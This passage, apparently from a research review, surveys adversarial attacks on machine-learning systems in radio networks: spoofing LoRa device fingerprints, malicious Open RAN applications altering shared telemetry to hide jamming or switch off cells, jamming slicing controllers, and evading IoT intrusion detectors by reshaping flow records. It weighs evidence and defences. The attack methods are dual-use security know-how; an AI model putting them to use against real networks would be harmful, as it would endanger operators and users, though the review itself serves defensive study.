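In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded packets from 20 devices in an office over five months. The devices used LoRa, a low-power radio technology for IoT, and stood two metres from the receiver with a clear line of sight. The classifiers learned to tell ten devices apart, and their accuracy stayed above 92% on different days.

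An attacker with full knowledge of the model and each packet could use PGD to reduce one classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% with a perturbation 30 dB weaker than the signal. Impersonating a chosen device took more power. At −30 dB, 21% of packets passed as that device, compared with 72% at −25 dB and 99% at −5 dB.

A universal perturbation could cause at most about 90% of packets to be misidentified, because at high power the classifier assigned every packet to the same device, which was correct for a tenth of them. This makes identification useless but does not let the attacker impersonate a chosen device.

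Ma and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know about timing. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical preamble symbols, each about a millisecond long at the settings they used. Their simulated attacker listened to two of these to synchronise, waited up to another millisecond, and then added the perturbation to the rest. This worked better than sending the perturbation without synchronising. It worked less well than covering the whole preamble, but more power made up much of that difference. The long, publicly known preamble helps the attacker, and many faster radio systems would leave much less time to react.

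In the hardest test, the attacker's devices and type of network differed from the victim's, and the attacker's timing was imperfect. The universal perturbation still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified at −18 dB, compared with about 0.4% for Gaussian noise.

However, the researchers added all these perturbations in software to the spectrogram that the classifier reads, after the receiver had processed the signal. A spectrogram shows how a signal's power is spread over frequency and time. The spectrogram of two combined signals is not the sum of their separate spectrograms, so an attacker would have to find a radio signal that produces the desired change. The −18 dB is also a ratio between spectrograms, not a measure of the power a transmitter would need.

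### Simulated, recorded and transmitted signals

| Study | Source of the signals | How the perturbation reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Simulation | Added to the input, with random time shifts in one test |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulation | Through a simulated channel, perfectly timed |
| Zolotukhin and colleagues | Simulation; real measurements for jamming detection | Added to the input |
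| Lei and colleagues | Simulation | Added to the received values |
| Saini and colleagues | Simulation | Added at the antennas, perfectly timed |
| Ma and colleagues | Radio recordings of real devices | Added to the spectrogram in software, with imperfect timing in some tests |

None of these six studies transmitted a perturbation. Tests over a cable fall between simulation and radio transmission in realism, because they include the flaws of real hardware but no fading and little interference. Ma and colleagues mention one earlier study of device identification, by Bao and colleagues (2022), that used signals from a wired set-up.

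The term "over the air" does not always mean that an attack was transmitted by radio. Kim and colleagues use it for attacks through simulated channels. Ma and colleagues cite *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which is about locating devices, but its title alone does not establish that anyone transmitted the attack. An assessor should look for a stated transmit power, distance and antenna position before counting a result as a radio test.

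### Comparison with ordinary jamming

Calculated perturbations are clearly more effective than noise of equal power when they arrive as designed. This held even when the attacker lacked some information. Sadeghi and Larsson's attacker did not know the model or the timing, and Saini and colleagues' attacker did not know the transmitter's channel. However, neither attacker had to deal with a channel's effects on their own signal.

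Kim and colleagues did model that channel, and their least informed attacker gained little from trying to allow for it. This is probably because of the phase error described earlier, which can cancel or reverse a perturbation's effect. Noise has no intended direction, so the same error doesn't weaken it. On this evidence, nobody has shown that a perturbation beats a jammer of equal power when the attacker knows neither their own channel nor the model. A direct test would send both from the same antenna and compare the errors they cause, and it should include a jammer that targets the pilots.

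For decoders and neural receivers, the main difference between an adversarial attack and jamming is the power required, because both destroy blocks of data when they succeed. Saini and colleagues measured an 8.5 dB advantage over noise, which is modest in practice. If received power falls with distance to the power of 2.7, a plausible figure for a city, a noise jammer can make up the difference by moving to about half the distance from the receiver. The weaker adversarial signal would still be useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

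In fingerprinting and jamming detection, a targeted perturbation could achieve what noise cannot, even if it needed more power than noise. Noise cannot make one device pass for a chosen other, and a jammer cannot hide by jamming harder. In the successful impersonations, however, the attacker knew the model and each packet in advance.

### Which defences held

Kim and colleagues trained their modulation classifier on extra copies of each signal with Gaussian noise added. With ten copies and a small amount of noise, accuracy improved at every attack power they tested. Accuracy on unperturbed signals did not fall, because the extra copies gave the large network more training data. More noise helped against strong perturbations but made the classifier worse against weak ones. The researchers do not report whether they recalculated the attack for each retrained classifier, as an adaptive test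 requires.

Kim and colleagues also used randomised smoothing on incoming signals, with 20 noisy copies of each. In one example, 14 copies got the correct label and 6 got the attacker's, so the classifier gave no label. In another, all 20 got the correct label. They report these two cases but no overall certified accuracy. With only 20 copies, even a unanimous vote guarantees the label, at 95% confidence, only against perturbations with a norm up to about 1.1 times the noise's standard deviation. The noise, spread over 256 input values, has a norm about 15 times that limit.

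In Saini and colleagues' tests, the receivers' LDPC decoder appeared to protect against the original attack but not against a changed one. In Lei and colleagues' tests, conventional belief propagation resisted perturbations well, but only those made for another decoder. An operator could keep a belief propagation decoder as a fallback, though it would make slightly more errors in normal conditions if the neural decoder is better.

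An operator could also use several receivers in different places, since a perturbation designed for one of Kim and colleagues' two receivers did not affect the other. An attacker who knows every channel can defeat this defence, but must learn another channel for each receiver added. Saini and colleagues point out that a receiver may also be able to estimate the attacker's channel. If it has several antennas, it could then try to suppress signals from that direction, as some anti-jamming systems do, but Saini and colleagues did not test this against their attacks.

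## Findings for Open RAN control applications

Control applications in Open RAN read their inputs from stored measurements, not directly from radio signals. An attacker who can change the stored values can enter the exact numbers an attack algorithm produces, without distortion from a radio channel. Most published attacks on these applications assume this write access, so their relevance depends on how an attacker could get it.

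### How telemetry reaches the applications

The base station's distributed and centralized units measure data rates, signal quality and load. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces where these measurements go. xApps receive them over the E2 interface, which also carries the xApps' commands back to the base station. rApps use slower management data and historical records, which arrive over the O1 interface.

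In the near-real-time RIC, a collecting component stores incoming records in a database. xApps read, write and change these records through a programming interface called the shared data layer. Because they share the database, xApps don't have to collect their own data and can use each other's results, but each one acts on whatever the database contains when it reads.

### What certificates and access rules should prevent

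In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues review the O-RAN Alliance's security requirements before presenting their attacks. The operator must give each xApp a signed certificate, which the RIC must check before letting the xApp use the shared data layer. The RIC also checks that nobody has altered the software package. Access rules then limit each application to the data its role requires. Similar rules apply to rApps.

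These checks establish who supplied an application, but not that its code is harmless. Gajjar and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that would let an attacker in:

- In a supply-chain failure, someone hides dormant code in a vendor's application or in a library it uses. The operator approves the package, and the code wakes up later. Most RICs do not monitor how applications behave after approval.
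- In a misconfiguration, the operator grants write access where read access would do, or leaves a database with its default password.

Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* that the O-RAN Alliance's security group found databases without authentication or authorisation.

To carry out a black-box attack through the database, a malicious application needs permission to read the victim's inputs and outputs, which it uses to train a surrogate model, and permission to change those inputs before the victim reads them. Letting only the collecting component write raw telemetry would block the second step, unless the malicious application legitimately prepares data for others, as an rApp that aggregates measurements from many cells does.

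### The first xApp studies

*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the first attack on an xApp through its shared database. The xApp identified the type of interference from an image of the signal, and the base station responded by changing its modulation or frequency. With white-box access and each pixel changed by at most 4%, PGD cut accuracy on simulated signals from 99.9% to zero. The mobile network was also simulated, and a small web server stood in for the shared data layer.

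In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) used real radios, with one user device, one base station and a jammer. Their xApp detected whether the uplink was being jammed. If it reported jamming, the base station adapted the modulation and coding to the conditions; otherwise, the base station used the fastest setting. A malicious xApp with full knowledge of the detection model tried to hide the jamming, so that the device would keep transmitting at a speed the channel could not support.

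One version of the xApp read spectrograms, and the other read four measurements: signal quality, data rate, block error rate and the current modulation and coding setting. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the measurement version. Throughput fell and block errors rose while the jammer was on.

Half the spectrograms in the dataset showed clean signals, so an attack that only hid jamming would leave about half the labels correct. The 0% figure therefore implies that either the test counted only jammed signals or the attack also made clean signals look jammed. Mistaking a clean signal for a jammed one does little harm here, because adapting to a clean channel still allows a high speed.

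The result for measurements is more relevant to Open RAN because the RIC mainly receives measurements, not the I/Q samples needed for spectrograms. Chiejina and colleagues explain that this is because the O-RAN Alliance's preferred division of the base station leaves low-level signal processing in the radio unit. The model that used measurements had only 60 inputs (four measurements over 15 time windows), compared with 16,384 pixels for the spectrogram model, yet it still failed almost completely under attack. However, the attack changed related measurements separately, which can produce combinations that no real link would report.

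### A black-box attack on an xApp

Gajjar and colleagues repeated the interference test without giving the attacker the model. Their malicious application recorded the victim's inputs and labels for 3,000 spectrograms, trained surrogate models on them, and used the surrogates to calculate perturbations. The table shows the victim's accuracy under universal perturbations at three budgets and under FGSM perturbations calculated separately for each input.

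| Surrogate | Agreement with victim | Universal, ε = 0.1 | Universal, ε = 0.3 | Universal, ε = 0.5 | Per-input FGSM, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own architecture | 98.9% | 90.2% | 60.3% | 35.8% | 5.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 96.9% | 84.7% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% | 50.3% |
| Single-layer network | 62.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 81.0% |

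The black-box attack, in which the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, worked only with large perturbations. At the largest perturbation budget, it cut accuracy to 37.3%, compared with 35.8% for an attacker who knew the architecture. The gap was 14 percentage points at ε = 0.3, and at ε = 0.1 no universal perturbation from a different architecture cut accuracy below 96%.

Gajjar and colleagues also compare universal perturbations with FGSM by the average size of the change. Their formula is a Euclidean norm, but the reported values fit an average change per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range. For the four surrogates that differed from the victim, universal perturbations at ε = 0.5 changed each pixel by about 0.15 on average and left the victim 61% accurate. FGSM at ε = 0.2 changed each pixel by about 0.19 on average and left it 65% accurate. ResNet50 was an exception,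 with FGSM lowering accuracy much more.

The single-layer surrogate agreed with the victim model only 62% of the time, not far above chance for two labels, but its universal perturbation still cut the victim's accuracy to 72%. Some of that loss may come from how much the perturbation changed the image, but the study has no comparison with random noise of the same size.

#### Speed and the live network

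Per-input FGSM was too slow for this xApp. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, it took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram and missed 64.5% of them. With DenseNet121, it took 4 seconds and missed 87.5%. These shares are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving every half-second, so they depend on the attacker's hardware and surrogate. Chiejina and colleagues' loop also took about half a second, but their per-input attacks still lowered throughput. They calculated gradients on the victim's own network, which has only about 164,000 parameters, while the two surrogates have millions. In their live test, FGSM did slightly more harm than PGD, which they attribute to FGSM's speed. An attacker with a small, accurate surrogate might therefore not need a universal perturbation.

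In a live test, Gajjar and colleagues sent uplink traffic, switched on a jammer and compared a universal perturbation with per-input FGSM, using MobileNetV2 for both. Under the universal perturbation, the xApp missed the interference, so the base station kept a fixed modulation and coding setting, throughput fell and block errors rose. Per-input FGSM had an inconsistent effect because the xApp sometimes still classified its input correctly. The researchers plot these results as curves and report no average loss. They rejected DenseNet121 as too slow, although its universal perturbation was much stronger and, like MobileNetV2's, would have needed no calculation during the attack.

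In this scenario, the jammer does the direct damage, and the malicious xApp prevents the network from responding to it. Base stations normally adapt modulation and coding continuously without waiting for a classifier, so the same classification error might do less harm in an ordinary network.

### Switching off cells through a power-saving rApp

The second target of Gajjar and colleagues was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. A coverage cell serves a wide area, and two smaller capacity cells add bandwidth at busy times. The rApp reads the share of radio resources in use in these cells and their neighbours, then chooses one of six actions: switching on or off the first capacity cell, the second, or both. The researchers trained and tested it on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes.

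The attacks used a targeted universal perturbation. The first three results columns show how often the model chose the attacker's target action, and the last shows how often it chose any wrong action. Both rates are calculated over all attempted attacks.

| Surrogate | Target action, ε = 0.2 | Target action, ε = 0.3 | Target action, ε = 0.5 | Any wrong action, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model (white-box) | 41.2% | 52.4% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
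| MobileNet | 11.4% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 37.6% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 0.0% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| Single-layer network | 18.6% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

The best black-box attack had a success rate of 68.8%, against 78.6% for the white-box attack. MobileNet's rate more than tripled between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, so this result also depends on a large budget. DenseNet's rate fell over the same range. Gajjar and colleagues attribute such falls to clipping, which keeps altered values within the valid range. An attacker with the larger budget could still use the better perturbation from the smaller one, so the figures at ε = 0.5 understate the success rate possible with DenseNet.

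The researchers measured the effect on users by running the rApp on a commercial emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at a busy time. Users of those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cell and overloaded it, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly. The researchers plotted the drop but did not give its size.

Attack speed matters less here because records are 15 minutes apart. Even with PGD, which takes 3.6 seconds per input, one computer could alter data for about 250 sites in that time. A well-funded attacker could use more computers to cover thousands of sites.

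### Distillation and adversarial training

Defensive distillation aims to reduce sensitivity to small input changes by training a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of plain labels. Chiejina and colleagues found that it restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for measurements, and did better than adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

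Gajjar and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with adversarial training protecting better than distillation. To bring the xApp's accuracy down to 50%, an attacker had to increase the average change per pixel by only 0.05 against distillation, but by 0.16 against adversarial training, to a total of 0.35, or about a third of the full pixel range. Adversarial training also protected the rApp better overall, although distillation worked better against targeted attacks at small budgets.

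Differences in the tests explain much of this. Chiejina and colleagues trained on adversarial examples at a single small perturbation budget (0.02), while Gajjar and colleagues used seven budgets up to 0.5. Distillation can also hide gradients without removing the weakness, and Carlini and Wagner had defeated it on image models by 2016. An attacker who calculates perturbations on a surrogate model does not need the distilled model's gradients. Chiejina and colleagues' attacks relied on gradients and did not exceed ε = 0.1, so their results are weak evidence that distillation works.

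The adversarial training result may also be too favourable, because the defenders generated their training examples with DenseNet121, the same surrogate architecture the attacker used. A real operator would not know which surrogate the attacker had chosen.

### Attacks on traffic steering

Traffic steering moves users between cells to give them better service. One xApp collects measurements, a second looks for users with unusual service quality, a third predicts the quality each user would get in neighbouring cells, and a fourth decides whether to move them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) demonstrated an early attack on this chain, launched from a user device.

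The dishonest cell in *Rogue Cell* attacks through the measurements it normally reports, so it needs no malicious xApp or write access to the database. It trains a substitute for the prediction model and uses HopSkipJump to find false reports that raise the cell's predicted quality. HopSkipJump requires labels, so the researchers divided the predictions into four levels, from poor to excellent. They tested the attack on a simulated network of six cells and 50 users, connected to the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC. On average, the dishonest cell received about three and a half times as many users as in the honest scenario (248.5% more).

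The researchers also built a detector that learns how each cell's reports normally relate to those of other cells, so it can flag a false report that doesn't fit conditions in the rest of the network. The detector was 99.2% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.978. A stronger test would use reports exaggerated just enough to attract extra users to a cell without triggering an alarm.

### Attacks on learned slicing

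In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) use a jammer to disrupt a slicing controller without touching its stored data. Their simulated cell has 11 blocks of radio resources per time slot. A broadband slice needs five, a slice for urgent, highly reliable traffic needs three, and a slice for IoT devices needs one. The controller uses reinforcement learning to choose which slices to serve, and it loses reward when a slice misses its service guarantee.

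The attacker can jam up to five blocks and uses reinforcement learning to choose them. Its reward is the number of failed transmissions, which it counts by listening for devices' requests to resend. It learned to jam the urgent and IoT slices together, which takes four blocks, instead of the broadband slice alone, which takes five. Violations rose sharply for the urgent and IoT slices and hardly changed for broadband. When the jamming stopped, the controller's reward returned to normal and all three slices recovered, with broadband recovering fastest.

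The attack is closer to poisoning than to evasion because it corrupts the reward the controller keeps learning from. The method comes from *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021), which measured how long a controller takes to recover after an attack.

Tashman and Cherkaoui's settings make it hard to separate damage to the controller from ordinary jamming. The three slices together need nine of the 11 blocks, so the controller can always serve all of them. A fixed rule that served every slice would have lost the same jammed transmissions. The test needs such a rule as a baseline, and more demand than the cell can meet. If the controller then had more violations than the fixed rule, or recovered more slowly, the difference would be due to what the controller had learned.

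The study is still relevant to the myopic attackers described earlier because it shows another way for someone outside the network to harm a slicing service. The jammer needs no subscription and works from what it can pick up by radio. It estimates the available blocks from the cell's transmissions and scheduling activity, and it also detects the devices' requests to resend.

### The energy cost of mitigation

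Defences also use electricity, but few studies measure how much. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, published in August 2026, tested a defence against poisoning. The defence splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by vote, so an attacker who corrupts a few samples can affect only a few of the votes.

When the training data was split into 15 parts, with a model trained on each, accuracy stayed around 80% as the share of poisoned data rose to 40%. Splitting the data into 500 parts left each model with so little that accuracy fell to about 50%. It also increased the energy used for training by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10%. A base station drawing two kilowatts would use 200 watt-hours in six minutes. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

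These figures compare two settings of one defence, not a defended model with an undefended one. The models also classified ordinary photographs on desktop computers, so the figures do not transfer directly to a RIC.

Other defences differ in when they add computation. Gajjar and colleagues' adversarial training increased the number of training samples from 1,500 to 12,000, so each pass through the data takes about eight times as much computation, but the trained xApp runs as fast as before. A vote among 15 models adds computation to every decision, which matters more for an xApp that makes a decision every second than for an rApp that makes one every 15 minutes.

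### Whether an attacker would need an adversarial example

An attacker who can write telemetry has simpler options than adversarial examples. A malicious application could hide jamming from the interference xApp by replacing the new record with an old one from a quiet period, or get a busy cell switched off by reporting that it is nearly empty. Neither attack requires a surrogate model, and even a perfect model would give the wrong answer. The xApp and rApp studies above do not compare adversarial examples with this kind of falsification, so they do not show how much adversarial examples add to it.

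A malicious application with wider permissions could attack the network without targeting the models. Dayaratne and colleagues describe a malicious xApp that sends its own commands to base stations, floods the system that carries messages between xApps, or misdirects those messages. Attackers could also exploit ordinary software flaws. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, found 20 catalogued O-RAN vulnerabilities that came from research papers. Researchers had found 18 of them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed inputs until it fails.

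Attackers might still choose adversarial examples partly because they can be harder to notice. A flood of messages is obvious, and an empty cell at rush hour looks suspicious, but a small change to the input could pass for measurement error and make the victim application look faulty. However, the universal perturbations that worked best were large, and Gajjar and colleagues did not test whether a plausibility check would catch them. The detector in *Rogue Cell* suggests that such checks can work.

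Scale is a weaker argument because a simple rule that halves every reported load can alter data for thousands of cells at once, just as one universal perturbation can.

Third-party applications make the strongest case for taking this threat seriously. An operator may let an outside company's rApp prepare load data without letting it control any cells. By altering the data, that rApp can cause a cell shutdown it has no permission to order. The threat is therefore credible even where the access rules work as intended, although the rApp could exploit the same gap by reporting a false load.

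Protecting the telemetry should come before making each model more robust. Operators can restrict who writes each kind of record, have the source sign it, and compare it with independent measurements. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes checking whether measurements make sense and change plausibly over time. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes comparing running applications with trusted reference measurements, then isolating altered ones or reducing their privileges. This would catch an application modified after approval but would probably miss one that was malicious from the start, because the reference would include the malicious code.

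Signatures would not stop the dishonest cell either, since it is a legitimate source of the data and would sign its own false reports. Robust models and cross-checks between cells matter most against this attacker.

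## Findings for IoT traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors

An attacker on an infected device can usually influence an intrusion detector's flow records only through the packets the device sends.

### How packets become flow records

Monitoring software groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol. When the exchange ends or goes quiet, an exporter such as Argus, CICFlowMeter or nProbe turns the group into one flow record. CICFlowMeter calculates about 80 numbers for each flow, including the average and longest gaps between packets. Kumar and colleagues delete the addresses, ports and timestamps before training so that the detector learns how traffic behaves rather than which machine sent it.

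Engineers usually detect botnets and floods with a classifier trained on flows labelled benign or malicious. A flood tends to produce a high packet rate with few replies, while an infected device looking for new victims tends to open many short connections. An autoencoder needs only benign traffic for training. The one in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* has an alarm threshold that would flag 5% of the benign training samples as malicious.

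### The main datasets

| Dataset | Benign traffic | Malicious traffic | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | Testbed at UNSW Canberra, partly simulated devices | Floods, scans, keylogging, data theft | 72 million records, plus a 5% sample |
| ToN-IoT | Industrial and IoT testbed at UNSW Canberra | Floods, scans, ransomware, backdoors, password and web attacks | Network traffic, sensor telemetry, operating-system data |
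| N-BaIoT | IoT devices | The Mirai and Gafgyt botnets | 115 traffic statistics per row |
| UQ-IoT-IDS-2021 | One week from real phones, televisions, cameras and speakers | Nine types, including scans, password guessing and floods | Packet captures |
| NF-UQ-NIDS | Several IoT and general datasets in one format | 20 categories | 12 million flow records, 77% benign |

Many studies use general datasets, such as UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CICDDoS2019, instead of IoT-specific ones. Their results may not apply to IoT networks, where devices behave more regularly than office computers.

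High scores on N-BaIoT should be treated with caution. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of the 1.77 million rows they loaded were duplicates. They also found that one feature, a measure of timing variation between two machines, was enough to label 98.9% of a sample correctly. They removed the duplicates and that feature before testing.

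### An attack from outside the network

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, assume an attacker who can't query the detector or see its training data. The attacker builds a similar network, trains a surrogate on its traffic and relies on adversarial examples transferring from the surrogate to the detector. But in the experiment, the surrogate and the detector learned from two halves of the same dataset. Traffic from an imitation network would match the detector's training data less closely, so the results are probably close to the best this method can do.

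The flow records have 13 features. The attacker can directly change three: the duration, the packets sent and the bytes sent. Five more, such as totals and rates, depend on these. The other five, including the ports and the packets that come back, stay fixed. The attack, called D2TC (Distance to Target Center), moves the three controllable features towards the average benign flow:

x'(f) = x(f) + c · t · (M(f) − x(f))

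Here M(f) is the benign average of feature f, c is a small constant and t is the round number. If c is 0.1, the malicious flow lasts 0.2 seconds and the average benign flow lasts 2.2 seconds, D2TC tries a duration of 0.4 seconds in the first round and 0.6 in the second. In each round it changes the duration alone, then the packets, then the bytes, then combinations, and moves any invalid value back into its allowed range. It stops when the surrogate labels the flow benign, or after ten rounds.

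XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, detected all the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) traffic in the BoT-IoT dataset before the adversarial attack and 14% afterwards. In the ToN-IoT dataset, its detection rate for DDoS traffic fell from 96% to 38%. For backdoor traffic, the detection rates of all four kinds of detector fell from over 90% to under 10%.

Debicha and colleagues conclude that duration is especially important, since D2TC often disguised floods by changing only their duration. But D2TC tries duration first and stops at the first success, so the search order partly explains this result.

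The researchers also describe the changes as subtle because the average duration changed by no more than about 1.2 seconds, but that can be a large change for a flood. Ten packets in 0.1 seconds is a rate of 100 per second, and stretching the flow to 1.1 seconds cuts the rate to about nine. The researchers altered flow records and did not send the slower traffic to test whether it could still overload a target. They also did not run D2TC without its constraints, so the effect of those constraints is unknown.

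### Passing for another device

Some networks use traffic to identify what kind of device has joined, so they can, for example, stop a light bulb from contacting an office server. A smart plug that sends a short status message every minute produces very different traffic from a camera that streams video, even if both encrypt their data.

To benefit from fooling such a classifier, an attacker needs a targeted attack. An attacker who controls an infected bulb gains nothing if the network mistakes the bulb for a plug with the same restrictions. The bulb has to pass for a device with wider permissions. The attacker could easily adapt D2TC by replacing the benign average with the average for the desired device. A bulb can resemble a camera by adding packets and padding, but a camera that is streaming video can't reduce its traffic enough to resemble a bulb. These expectations remain untested,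 because Debicha and colleagues and the other 2026 studies of traffic models covered here attacked only intrusion detectors.

### What a filter can hide

Kumar and colleagues tested NetDiffuser, the diffusion-based attack described earlier, with white-box access to neural-network detectors. NetDiffuser changes only features that correlate weakly with the rest: 16 of 39 in UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 in CIC-IDS2017 and 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019. This helps keep a record consistent, but an attacker does not necessarily control these features. One of the paper's examples of a weakly correlated feature is the size of the smallest packet that the other machine sends back.

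The table compares NetDiffuser with plain FGSM, which can change every feature. The version of NetDiffuser shown also uses FGSM to choose its changes. MANDA is a filter meant to remove adversarial examples before they reach the detector. All figures are accuracies.

| Data and network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, then MANDA | NetDiffuser | NetDiffuser, then MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | 89.1% | 16.4% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 46.8% |
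| CIC-IDS2017, one hidden layer | 95.3% | 5.6% | 71.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | 99.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 64.4% |

FGSM did far more damage without the filter. This is the study's closest comparison of results with and without constraints, but the diffusion model also reshapes the data, so the gap is not due to the constraints alone.

NetDiffuser's largest lead over older attacks, 29.93 percentage points, is in the last row. The researchers sent no traffic, and they calculated success from the accuracy left after filtering. In that row, NetDiffuser alone lowered the detector's accuracy by only 2.4 points. Most of the loss appeared after the filter, MANDA, had discarded flows, apparently including many that the detector had labelled correctly. NetDiffuser is therefore strong evidence that adversarial traffic can mislead a filter, but here it hardly misled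 the detector itself.

### Foundation models and random noise

A tabular foundation model learns general patterns from many tables in advance. An operator gives it labelled flows as context, and it uses them to label new flows without being trained on local traffic. Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with 2,000 labelled flows each, and trained XGBoost on the same number.

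The attacker can query the target model and see its output probabilities. The attacker trains a surrogate neural network to imitate those probabilities, runs a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the surrogate, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the target. The attack may change each feature by up to ε standard deviations. It ignores protocol rules, and the researchers sent no traffic.

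They also tested random noise with the same limit. The table shows the largest lead of the attack over noise, in percentage points.

| Target | N-BaIoT | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 54.3 (ε = 0.3) | 38.0 (ε = 0.2) |
| TabICL | 51.4 (ε = 0.5) | 35.1 (ε = 0.05) |
| XGBoost | 52.0 (ε = 0.1) | 38.5 (ε = 0.3) |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's lead over noise alone against TabICL shrank to 0.6 points at ε = 0.5, so the high success rate at that budget reflects the model's general fragility rather than the attack's effectiveness. The success rate also counts benign flows that the model newly labels malicious, so the share of malicious flows that evade detection could be quite different.

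Attackers can also tamper with the labelled context, which is closer to poisoning. The researchers added a marker pattern to ten of the 2,000 flows and labelled them benign. Between 96% and 100% of malicious flows with the same marker were then classified as benign. The marker's values were ten standard deviations above average, so a simple range check might catch it. Attackers who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows to include had no systematic effect.

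### Which models resist best

Alatawi's study offers the widest comparison, with 15 detectors trained on NF-UQ-NIDS. The attacker had white-box access to one of them, a neural network, and used it as a surrogate for the other 14. The attacks could change any feature, and the study applied no traffic constraints and sent no traffic. The last column below shows an estimate of how many altered attacks each detector caught, again assuming that it still caught unaltered ones at its original rate.

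| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | Altered attacks caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 75% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 91% | 68% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 48% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 37% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
| Neural network used as the surrogate | 92% | 18% |

One ranking also appears in the D2TC results, where XGBoost caught 64% of altered flows on average, compared with 53% for random forests, 52% for single trees and 49% for nearest neighbours. Boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, does not reliably explain XGBoost's lead, because Alatawi's figures for CatBoost, another boosted model, are the same as those for a single tree.

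Tree ensembles are not generally safer than neural networks. In Alatawi's test, neural networks ranked near both the top and the bottom, and the weakest was the one whose gradients the attacker used. Nassiri and colleagues found that on N-BaIoT the attack's largest lead came at a smaller budget against XGBoost than against either foundation model. How much the attacker can change also matters. Zaro's tree detectors did far better than those of Vitorino and colleagues, whose attacker could change more. These comparisons did not include autoencoders, so their place in the ranking is unclear.

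Preprocessing can change the results as much as the choice of model. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tested a vote among six models on two datasets, with the same nominal attack budget. Accuracy under attack was 81% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which had 77 features, and 53% on UNSW-NB15, which had 190 after preprocessing. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the larger number of features, because small changes add up. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving the budget on UNSW-NB15 did not raise the ensemble's accuracy, which was then 51.5%.

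### When transfer works

Attacks transfer most easily when the surrogate and the target are trained on similar data and use the same features. Debicha et al., Alatawi, and Nassiri et al. all gave the attacker both advantages. Their results do not show how well an attack transfers to a detector that uses a different exporter or different features.

The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. In the D2TC tests, examples made on a random forest transferred best to all four targets. XGBoost detected 53% of them, compared with 63% of the examples made on another XGBoost model. One likely reason is that many trees must change their votes before a forest changes its answer, which pushes the flow further into the benign region.

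The choice of attack matters for a similar reason. In Alatawi's study, PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors, while JSMA and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack did worst. PGD and FGSM tend to use the whole perturbation budget. JSMA and Carlini-Wagner stop soon after a sample crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so another model may still classify it as malicious. DeepFool does not fit this explanation, since it also looks for a small change.

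A vote among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. When Alatawi combined the detectors that did best on clean data, between 52% and 60% of altered flows evaded detection, depending on the voting method, compared with an average of 56% for individual detectors. PGD attacks succeeded against the combined detectors up to 98% of the time.

### Defences

| Defence | Unaltered traffic | Altered traffic | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
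|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ensemble (Alatawi) | Balanced accuracy 0.98 on mixed traffic | Attack success 56% → 3% | No |
| Adversarial training (Olukola and Rahimi) | Accuracy 98.3% → 99.3% | Accuracy 80.9% → 80.3% | No |
| Combined warning signals (Olukola and Rahimi) | Accuracy 98.3% → 96.3% | Accuracy 80.9% → 84.8% | Only in two extra tests |
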